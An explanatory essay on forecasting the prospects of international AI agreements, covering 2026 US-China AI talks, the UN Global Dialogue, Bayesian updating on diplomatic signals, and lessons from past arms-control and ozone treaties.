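# Indicators and forecasting questions for the prospects of international AI agreements

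## What is being forecast, and where negotiations stand

An international AI regime is the set of agreements, institutions and shared rules through which states jointly govern artificial intelligence, whether or not they are legally binding. Parts of one already exist: a series of summit declarations, a United Nations forum, and a recently begun dialogue between the United States and China. No agreement yet limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. Governments, researchers and forecasters have no treaty text to study, so they judge the prospects of such an agreement from UN votes, expert surveys, betting markets, measures of computing power and the conduct of AI companies.

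"Will there be an AI agreement?" is a poor forecasting question because "agreement" can mean anything from a press release to a system of inspections. It helps to rank the possible agreements from weakest to strongest.

### The ladder of agreements

| Rung | What the states undertake | Example from another field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint statement | They declare a shared view or aim, with no duty in law | Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war |
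| Confidence-building measure | They take a modest practical step to reduce misunderstanding | The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 |
| Reporting duty | They must tell each other promptly about specified events | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Binding treaty | They accept obligations under international law | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system |
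| Verified limit on development | They accept a cap or ban on building something, and let others check | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with on-site inspections |

The most demanding AI agreement might limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model, which is called a compute threshold. It would also give other states some way to confirm that nobody has exceeded the limit.

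The rungs overlap slightly (the 1986 convention is itself a treaty, so it belongs on two), and states don't have to climb them in order. Legal force is also separate from strictness. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may be. So it is consistent to think that a new joint statement is nearly certain and a verified limit is very unlikely.

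A treaty also goes through stages before it becomes binding. Signature by a government's representative shows that the state intends to join, but usually doesn't yet commit it to the terms. Ratification is the state's formal acceptance of the obligations, often after a vote in its parliament. Entry into force is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it, generally after the number of ratifications set in the text is reached. The process can take decades. States began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and it is still not in force.

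### Indicators and forecasting questions

An indicator is an observable event or quantity that serves as evidence about something harder to observe, such as whether the neighbours plan to sell their house. An estate agent's photographer on their front lawn is a leading indicator, because photographers usually come before a sale. A removal van is a lagging indicator, because it arrives only afterwards. A freshly painted front door is ambiguous, because people paint both when they plan to sell and when they plan to stay.

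A forecasting question has a deadline and written resolution criteria, which name the source that settles the answer. For "Will the house at number 12 change hands by 30 June?", that source might be the land registry. Without such criteria, two friends could bet on the sale and then disagree about whether an accepted offer counts. Questions about treaties have the same problem. Signing a treaty is roughly like accepting an offer, and a question that asks only whether states will "agree" doesn't specify which stage counts.

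### The summits and the United Nations

The AI summits are the oldest of the current tracks. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later summits took place in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the Paris and Delhi meetings with growing international engagement and note that the series has hosts lined up through 2028. They also find that it still relies on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, which in their view limits its long-term effect on policy. Every summit so far has ended in a declaration or statement, so a forecaster would learn very little about the higher rungs from another one.

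The United Nations opened a second track in 2026 with its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and academics. The UN's new scientific panel on AI presented its first report there. The United States took part only at the working level, through a senior adviser whose remarks stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

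Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue's Geneva session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. This is a reason to doubt that the UN track will lead to limits on frontier models, because governments would have to sign them. The track may also be short. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has mandated nothing for the Dialogue after that, as participants pointed out in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

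Washington and Beijing have meanwhile been gathering partners. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership" with a pro-growth approach. In July, according to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and plans to seat in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Neither text is meant to restrain AI development. A carelessly worded question, such as "Will at least 25 states sign an agreement on AI in 2026?", would have resolved to yes that summer without providing evidence about whether states will agree to restraints.

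### The United States and China

According to the UN panel's report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%. A limit on frontier AI that left out either country would miss much of what it was meant to cover, so forecasters pay close attention to talks between the two.

That track moved quickly in 2026, at least at the lower levels of agreement. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News'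 *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it during trade talks in New York. Both were trade negotiators for their countries and were working on tariffs in the same round.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but made no binding deal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official wordings, which differ in small ways that would matter a great deal when resolving a forecasting question. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and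 the State Council "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

On Monday 28 September, three days after the visit ended, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. The spokesperson replied that China wants the UN to remain the main channel and is also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump had said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

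#### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure on the ladder. To become a reporting duty, it would need a list of events that governments must report and a deadline for reporting them, and neither is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

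Some people on the Chinese side apparently want to close that gap. Ahead of the November round, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three directions for the talks, drawing on a source close to the Chinese negotiators. Officials would work towards common grades of AI risk, including a shared definition of "major" risk. They would agree on which incidents a government must report, how fast, what information it must share and what follows if it doesn't. They would also give more countries a voice. Such reporting rules would move the channel up a full rung. These proposals come from only one side, though, and EconoTimes described a somewhat different American agenda, with checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. It noted that China's public summary did not list those topics.

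#### Shenzhen, and the missing November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, with exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries would go on competing. His plan included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

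Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also reported Trump's opposition, and said that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. This could be consistent with Trump's remarks, since a bilateral minimum is not global regulation. But BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and without an official text to support it, the claim deserves little weight.

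The most concrete result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a single sentence, he first said the understanding covered "any military decisions", then ruled out AI autonomy only for "major military actions". Later in the interview he again spoke only of major operations. A drone that picks its own target would violate the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice. For now it belongs on the bottom rung, and even that placement is shaky because the detail rests on one official's spoken summary.

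It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, the caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as due that month and mentioned no result. No official account of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly, the round may have been delayed, or both governments may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange.

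The question "Will the US and China hold AI talks in November 2026?" is now ambiguous. It resolves to yes if the Shenzhen meeting counts, and probably to no if a separate session of officials is required. A better question would ask whether both governments will have published, by a given date, a statement that officials held a session of the dialogue after 25 September. The next occasion for news is mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

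### An outcome with no past cases

All of this activity is on the lower rungs, while the outcome that most people in the field want to forecast is at the top, so no indicator has been tested against that outcome. An economist can check whether building permits predict housing construction by comparing decades of data on both. We can't do the same to check whether, say, a hotline between rivals makes a limit on frontier AI more likely, because there has never been such a limit. Nor can we treat the years without one as clear evidence that an indicator failed, since a signal from 2026 may still precede an agreement in 2029.

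Forecasters can fall back on weaker forms of cooperation and ask, for example, what changed before the September 2026 dialogue. But a dialogue requires a government to give up almost nothing, while a cap on training could make it lose its lead. Bessent backed the incident channel and in the same month insisted that American labs must stay ahead, and he saw no tension between the two. The reasons rivals set up a channel may have little to do with what would lead them to accept a cap. Forecasters can also borrow cases from nuclear weapons, ozone or climate, where states did eventually accept limits. Those cases include real successes, but using them assumes that AI is similar in the ways that mattered for reaching agreement.

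## How much a signal should change a forecast

A forecaster who reads that Washington and Beijing have set up an incident channel has to decide how far to move an estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a multiplication:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the signal appears when an agreement follows than when none does.

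Suppose a forecaster starts with a prior of 5% that a negotiation will succeed, and that a signal such as a joint working group precedes 60% of successful negotiations and 20% of failed ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Seeing the signal therefore raises the odds of success from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of about 14%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 negotiations, 50 succeed, and 30 of those have a working group. The other 950 fail, and 190 of those have a working group. So 220 negotiations have a working group, and only 30 of them, about 14%, succeed. The share is low even though most successes have a working group, because failures are far more common than successes.

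The absence of a signal is also evidence. If no working group forms, the ratio is 40/80, and the forecast falls from 5% to about 2.6%. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), makes the same point about military warning, where the steps an adversary hasn't taken to ready its forces may matter more than the ones it has.

For AI agreements, the 60% and the 20% are judgements, since nobody can look them up. It helps to judge separately how likely the news would be if a deal were coming and how likely it would be if no deal were coming. People often skip the second judgement, and then almost any friendly headline looks like strong evidence.

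### Overreacting to weak news

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how well people judge the strength of evidence. They showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. Almost everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. But when the decks were nearly alike, participants treated the card as about twice as informative as it was, and when the decks were very different, they adjusted too little. They overreacted when the likelihood ratio was below about 1.5 and underreacted when it was above about 2.

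The same pattern appeared among basketball fans predicting games, and in sports betting and stock option prices. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. A market on whether states will sign an AI treaty by 2031 is far from its outcome, so I expect its price to move too much after each summit.

However, the theory assumes that people know which way the news should move their forecast, and Augenblick and colleagues expect them to underreact when they don't. The direction of AI diplomacy news is often unclear. New American chip controls could mean that the two countries are giving up on cooperation, or that Washington wants something to bargain with.

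### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios only works if each signal adds new information. Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the AI dialogue, the AI incident channel and an agreement to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. A forecaster who gave each of these a ratio of 3 and multiplied them would go from 5% to 59% after one visit.

The three announcements probably share a cause, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent evidence. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) describes Trump as remarkably warm to Xi during the visit, and the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months. Two governments that want a friendly summit will look for several things to announce. Once we know they wanted one, the second and third announcements are much less surprising.

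The correct method is to estimate how informative the second signal is given the first. Suppose that, among cases where the governments have agreed on a channel, a dialogue also appears in 90% of those that lead to a stronger agreement and 85% of those that don't. The dialogue's likelihood ratio is then only 1.06, which raises the forecast from 13.6% to 14.3%.

### A small chance every year

The simplest way to compare forecasting questions with different deadlines is to assume that the chance of an agreement is the same each year. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one agreement within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2% a year, that is 9.6% over five years and 18% over ten.

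Under the model, a forecast with a fixed deadline should also fall when nothing happens, from 9.6% to 7.8% after one quiet year and to 5.9% after two. If a market's price stays at 10% through a year without news, its traders have in effect become more optimistic.

The assumption of a constant chance fails when leaders change. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and his term ends in January 2029. A forecaster might therefore give 0.5% a year to 2027 and 2028, and 3% a year to the three years after that. The five-year total is still 9.6%, but the chance by the end of 2028 is only 1%, compared with 4% in the constant model. Climate policy offers a precedent. The United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it and then gave notice to leave again (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), each time after a change of president.

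A long-run average is a poor guide after a crisis. An agreement might have an average chance of 2% a year because a serious AI incident has a 10% chance of happening each year, an agreement has a 20% chance of following one, and an agreement is very unlikely otherwise. The forecast for the next month should then be near zero before an incident and jump to 20% the day after one. If no agreement followed, the forecast should fall back as attention faded.

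### Three tests of a leading indicator

A leading indicator has to change early enough before an agreement to be useful. Invitations to a signing ceremony come before almost every treaty, but by then newspapers have already reported the deal.

To justify changing a forecast, an indicator has to move more often when an agreement follows than when none does. The likelihood ratio measures this difference, and for most diplomatic news it is close to 1. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little help in deciding which illness it is. Estimating the ratio properly requires a list of failed negotiations, which are harder to find than treaties.

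Lastly, the signal should be hard to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes this as the difficulty of sending a signal without taking the action that goes with it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends looking for costly signals, where the sender loses something by backing down. The loss can be political, as when a government makes a public commitment that audiences at home or abroad will remember. It can also be money spent at the start, such as on building facilities for testing AI models, or a continuing expense, such as accounting for the chips in data centres.

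Heuer's chapter uses an invented example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements get no weight, because he might promise restraint and then attack, or threaten an attack and do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do count as evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. By the same reasoning, a budget for inspecting foreign data centres would be better evidence about a limit on AI than a speech about responsible development. Expense alone doesn't make an action good evidence, because a government may build an expensive testing facility for purely domestic reasons, whether or not a treaty is in prospect.

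A signal can pass these tests for one rung of the ladder of agreements and fail them for another, so whether it is a leading indicator depends on which agreement it is supposed to predict. The September incident channel is itself a confidence-building measure, so it can't be a leading indicator of one. It may well predict a reporting duty, since governments need some way to send the reports. It is much less clear whether it predicts a verified limit, because two governments that fully intend to race would also want to avoid an accidental war. An agreed list of reportable incidents would come too late to predict a reporting duty, but it might help predict agreements on higher rungs.

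### Getting signals from a theory

Without past cases, forecasters can start from an account of how an agreement would come about and ask what to expect along the way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want a halt to the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The first four of the six stages in their pathway lead up to the agreement.

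The first step is a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese heads of state would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Both countries would start tracking chips and researching ways to verify compliance with later limits.

In the second stage, senior officials get secure communication channels. The two governments confidentially share information every year about their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. Other countries begin to join by disclosing their own data centres and large models, using the bilateral arrangements as a template.

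The third stage consists of negotiations on binding limits, including a cap on training compute, and trials of methods for checking how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage.

This suggests specific events to watch for, such as the first advance notice of a training run or the first third country to disclose its data centres. The events of 2026 fit the stages only loosely. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but it came before any declaration of the kind described in the first. The November understanding about military decisions looks like part of that declaration, but so far the evidence for it is Bessent's description.

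Events that happen out of order should count very little against the theory, because Scher and colleagues call their sequence only "one possible pathway" and a hypothetical scenario. Events that follow the sequence shouldn't count for much in its favor either, because a forecaster has no reason to expect a particular order if the theory allows any.

It's more useful to compare the hypothesis with its rivals. One rival is that states will agree suddenly after a shock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a story in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, treat it as a warning shot and then restrict the size of new training runs. The paper presents this story as plausible, but not necessarily as its main prediction. Another rival is that the AI talks are a by-product of trade talks and will last only as long as those go well. Heuer's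 method is to put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Possible event | Trust builds in stages | A shock brings agreement | AI talks depend on trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another leaders' statement on AI | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Likely | Unlikely before a shock | Unlikely |
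| The AI dialogue outlasts a collapse of the trade truce | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| A limit on training with no earlier stages | Unlikely | Likely after a shock | Unlikely |

The event in the top row would get the most press coverage, but it doesn't help choose between the theories. The other rows suggest that a limit that arrived without the earlier steps would be strong evidence against the staged theory. So would a channel that worked well for years without either government starting to notify the other about training runs. Supporters of the theory should say in advance how many years they would allow, because otherwise they can always reply that the next stage is still coming.

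Scher and colleagues think the main obstacle is political will, and that leaders would act if they understood the risks. They expect states to take more demanding steps as that will grows. If they're right, the early steps may result from concern about AI and do little to create it. A channel that officials set up to make a summit go well would then predict much less than one set up because both leaders were frightened.

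### Why composite scores mislead

These signals can't be reliably combined into one index of treaty readiness because there are too few past cases to estimate the weights. A statistician could estimate which signals mattered most from hundreds of cases, but with five cases and ten signals, many different sets of weights would fit the past perfectly and produce different forecasts. For limits on frontier AI, there are no past successes to fit.

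A table in Finke shows that changing the weights can change which option ranks first, even when the ratings stay the same. It rates conditions under which states might later loosen a limit on AI, marking each as low, medium or high on accuracy, verifiability, respect for sovereignty and precedent. Finke doesn't add up the ratings, but if we count low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, a fixed time limit comes first among the six fully rated options, with 9 points. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If we give them weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, progress in preparedness (safety research and society's readiness for AI) comes first, and the time limit falls to joint third.

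An index also tends to count one cause several times, as with the September announcements, and an average lets a high score on one signal make up for a zero on another. If a verified limit needs both willing leaders and a way to check compliance, ten out of ten for willingness and zero for checking should give a forecast close to zero, but the average is five. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* similarly warns against adding up the points in favour of a hypothesis, because anyone can make a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable view. It gives more weight to evidence that is clearly inconsistent with a hypothesis. Reporting the signals separately makes such evidence easier to see.

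Scores become less informative once governments know about them. Finke expects that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy whatever condition an agreement set for loosening its limits, regardless of the condition's purpose, and that someone who wanted the limits to stay could deliberately cause AI incidents. Similarly, states that wanted to look cooperative could raise their scores on an index by holding more meetings. Suppose that working groups used to precede 60% of successful negotiations and 20% of failed ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If governments now set them up for show, so that they precede 50% of failures and still 60% of successes, the ratio falls to 1.2. A new working group should then raise a 5% forecast to only about 6%, but a forecaster who relies on the old records would still raise it to 14%.

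## What came before past arms control and environmental treaties

States have signed treaties limiting nuclear tests, biological weapons, land mines and ozone-depleting chemicals, but none limiting frontier AI. The histories of those treaties show which signals a forecaster could have seen, and how early. The lead times below run from each signal to the day states began signing the treaty.

### The Partial Test Ban, 1963

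On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground tests legal. The first practical step came in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a complete ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, as Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a site needed inspecting. Even so, the day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same.

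The resulting testing moratorium lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. By the spring of 1960, negotiators had left only two issues for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the prospect of a deal there disappeared. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing in September 1961, President John F. Kennedy followed, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons over 1961 and 1962. A forecaster following the talks would have been most hopeful in April 1960, three years before the treaty, and probably pessimistic in the summer of 1962, a year before it.

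The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, about nine months before the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed. Burr and Montford write that the crisis made both sides keener on a test ban but didn't settle their dispute over inspections. American officials first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then thought 8 to 10 would be enough, and by the end Kennedy would consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. The two sides never closed that gap, and they got their treaty by leaving out underground tests, which were the reason for the inspections. A forecaster extrapolating from the narrowing gap would have wrongly predicted a comprehensive ban.

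The last signals came in the eight weeks before the signing. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech on 10 June, and the two superpowers agreed on 20 June to set up the Washington–Moscow hotline. On 2 July, less than five weeks before the signing, Khrushchev accepted a ban limited to the three environments, according to the Arms Control Association. The hotline is a poor example of a leading indicator because it began working only on 30 August, after the signing, and because both it and the treaty were partly responses to the Cuban missile crisis.

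A forecaster in 1963 couldn't have known some of the motives for a treaty. Kennedy and his advisers hoped it would isolate China, which was close to having its own bomb, and they discussed joint military action with Moscow if China didn't stop. Burr and Montford could later read about this in declassified papers.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Diplomats had long treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject, which held up progress because many states wanted to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent. On 10 July 1969, 33 months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted that a ban cover both. On 25 November 1969, about 28 months before the signing, President Richard Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and ordered a plan to dispose of American stocks. Canada,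 Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no such weapons.

Talks throughout 1970 produced no agreement. The Soviet Union and its allies broke the deadlock on 30 March 1971 by proposing a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins. Events then moved predictably. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the convention, the superpowers submitted identical drafts in August, the UN General Assembly commended the text by 110 votes to 0 in December, and states began signing on 10 April 1972.

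Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) attributes Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons partly to the success of nuclear deterrence and to the weapons' impracticality for strategic goals. The decision looks like a credible signal of commitment because it meant destroying real weapons, but it was a weaker signal if those weapons had little military value. Their low value could also explain both the renunciation and the treaty, in which case the renunciation may have done less to cause the treaty than the dates suggest. A government's willingness to give up something it doesn't much want is also poor evidence of whether it would give up a lead in AI.

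According to the same account, the Soviet Union supported the ban without intending to comply with it. The convention had no inspection system, so Moscow gave up very little by signing. In 1972, a forecasting question on whether the convention would be signed would have resolved yes, and one on whether its signatories would stop making biological weapons should have resolved no.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

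In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Oregon soon banned CFCs in aerosols, consumer companies stopped using them, and American agencies phased out most of their use in spray cans later in the decade. These restrictions came roughly ten years before the Montreal Protocol, and for much of the time in between, the signs were unfavorable to an agreement. By the early 1980s, new reports had cut the estimate of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had stopped funding its search for alternatives.

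The national bans mattered partly because they had the side effect of giving American producers a reason to prefer rules that also bound their competitors. European governments rejected the American approach, so European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols while American companies lost an estimated 20% of the global market, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

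In March 1985, 30 months before the Montreal Protocol, states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The convention covered research, cooperation and monitoring but did not control CFCs, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* notes. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal negotiations on controls began in December 1986 and ended on 16 September 1987 with the protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century.

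#### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In June 1986 two of its scientists reviewed the evidence and found that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted that output shouldn't rise. DuPont waited until the industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, had announced its support for international limits, then publicly announced its own in September 1986. This gave forecasters a year's lead time before the Montreal Protocol was signed. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) records that government experts were also discussing controls that month, at a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, from 8 to 12 September.

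Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was mainly pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Customers wouldn't switch unless governments made them. DuPont's environmental manager also expected strict American rules unless industry acted first. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, similarly treats corporate control of technology as a major part of the explanation, because new chemicals could largely solve the problem of ozone loss.

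On 26 September 1986, DuPont said it saw no immediate hazard from current CFC emissions but backed a protocol to limit them worldwide, as it explained in a letter to the journal *Environmental Conservation*. This was a smaller commitment than later retellings suggest. When states signed the protocol a year later, a DuPont spokeswoman still denied any need for cutbacks imposed by treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The company's pledge to phase out CFCs altogether, which Glas defended in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, came only after the protocol, so it is a lagging indicator. The 1986 statement was good evidence for some kind of international limit but much weaker evidence for a 50% cut.

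#### The ozone hole as one signal among several

In 1986, the year before the Montreal Protocol was signed, scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused the ozone hole. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the protocol rested on theories about future dangers rather than proven facts. The hole drew public attention to the dispute over CFCs, but other things were also changing, including DuPont's position and the threat of domestic regulation.

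The outcome was still uncertain in mid-1987 because the US government was divided. Several departments wanted to reopen the science and opposed the second stage of cuts. In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the benefits of a freeze followed by a 20% cut would be about 100 times the costs, and said a further 30% cut also looked justified. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he didn't have the answers, and within days he overruled the objectors, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). He made the decision less than three months before the protocol, and the White House chose not to publicise it.

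Benedick also recalled that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought governments could agree on any strong controls. DuPont's shift was public by then, so the doubters apparently either gave it too little weight or reasonably noted that DuPont hadn't endorsed strong controls.

### The Mine Ban Treaty, 1997

The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel land mines in October 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, and other countries soon adopted export moratoria. An export ban is a fairly easy step for a government that keeps its own mines, and the United States has never joined the treaty.

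The obvious place to negotiate a landmine ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN framework that works by consensus and has since hosted the talks on autonomous weapons. Its review conference ended in May 1996 with tighter rules on how armies could use mines but no ban. Five months later, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a ban outside that framework and sign it by the end of 1997. They agreed on a text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, 19 months after the review conference and 14 months after Axworthy's invitation. A forecaster watching only the Convention's talks would have read the May 1996 result as bad news.

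The new forum worked because states that wanted a ban no longer needed the agreement of states that didn't. Russia, China and the United States all stayed out of the mine ban. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, cited in Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), has argued that it's hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon haven't ratified it. Scharre and Lamberth nonetheless count the mine ban as largely successful. Crootof's objection is much more serious for a limit on frontier AI, because the two countries that would be most tempted to stay out have most of the computing power.

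### The same signals where agreement failed

Expert meetings and voluntary restraint also occurred in negotiations that failed or stalled, so these four histories are weak evidence that either one leads to a treaty.

In June 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The proposal came ten months after the shock of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A UN scientific committee that included Soviet members found no technical reason to think control was impossible. But the United States kept building bombs and tested two at Bikini Atoll that July, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

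A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. President Bill Clinton proposed one in 1993 and the General Assembly endorsed the idea by consensus. By 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced that they had stopped production. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva set up a negotiating committee, which met for a few weeks and achieved nothing. An official expert group met in 2014 and 2015, but the talks didn't restart. States still disagree about whether the treaty should cover existing stockpiles, and any one of them can block progress in Geneva.

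The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had almost all the precursors of successful treaties, but it has not entered into force. An international group of seismologists had worked on detection since 1976, and the Soviet Union and the United States stopped testing in 1991 and 1992, respectively. When India blocked the text in Geneva in 1996, the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, much as the opponents of land mines changed forums. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including India and the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999.

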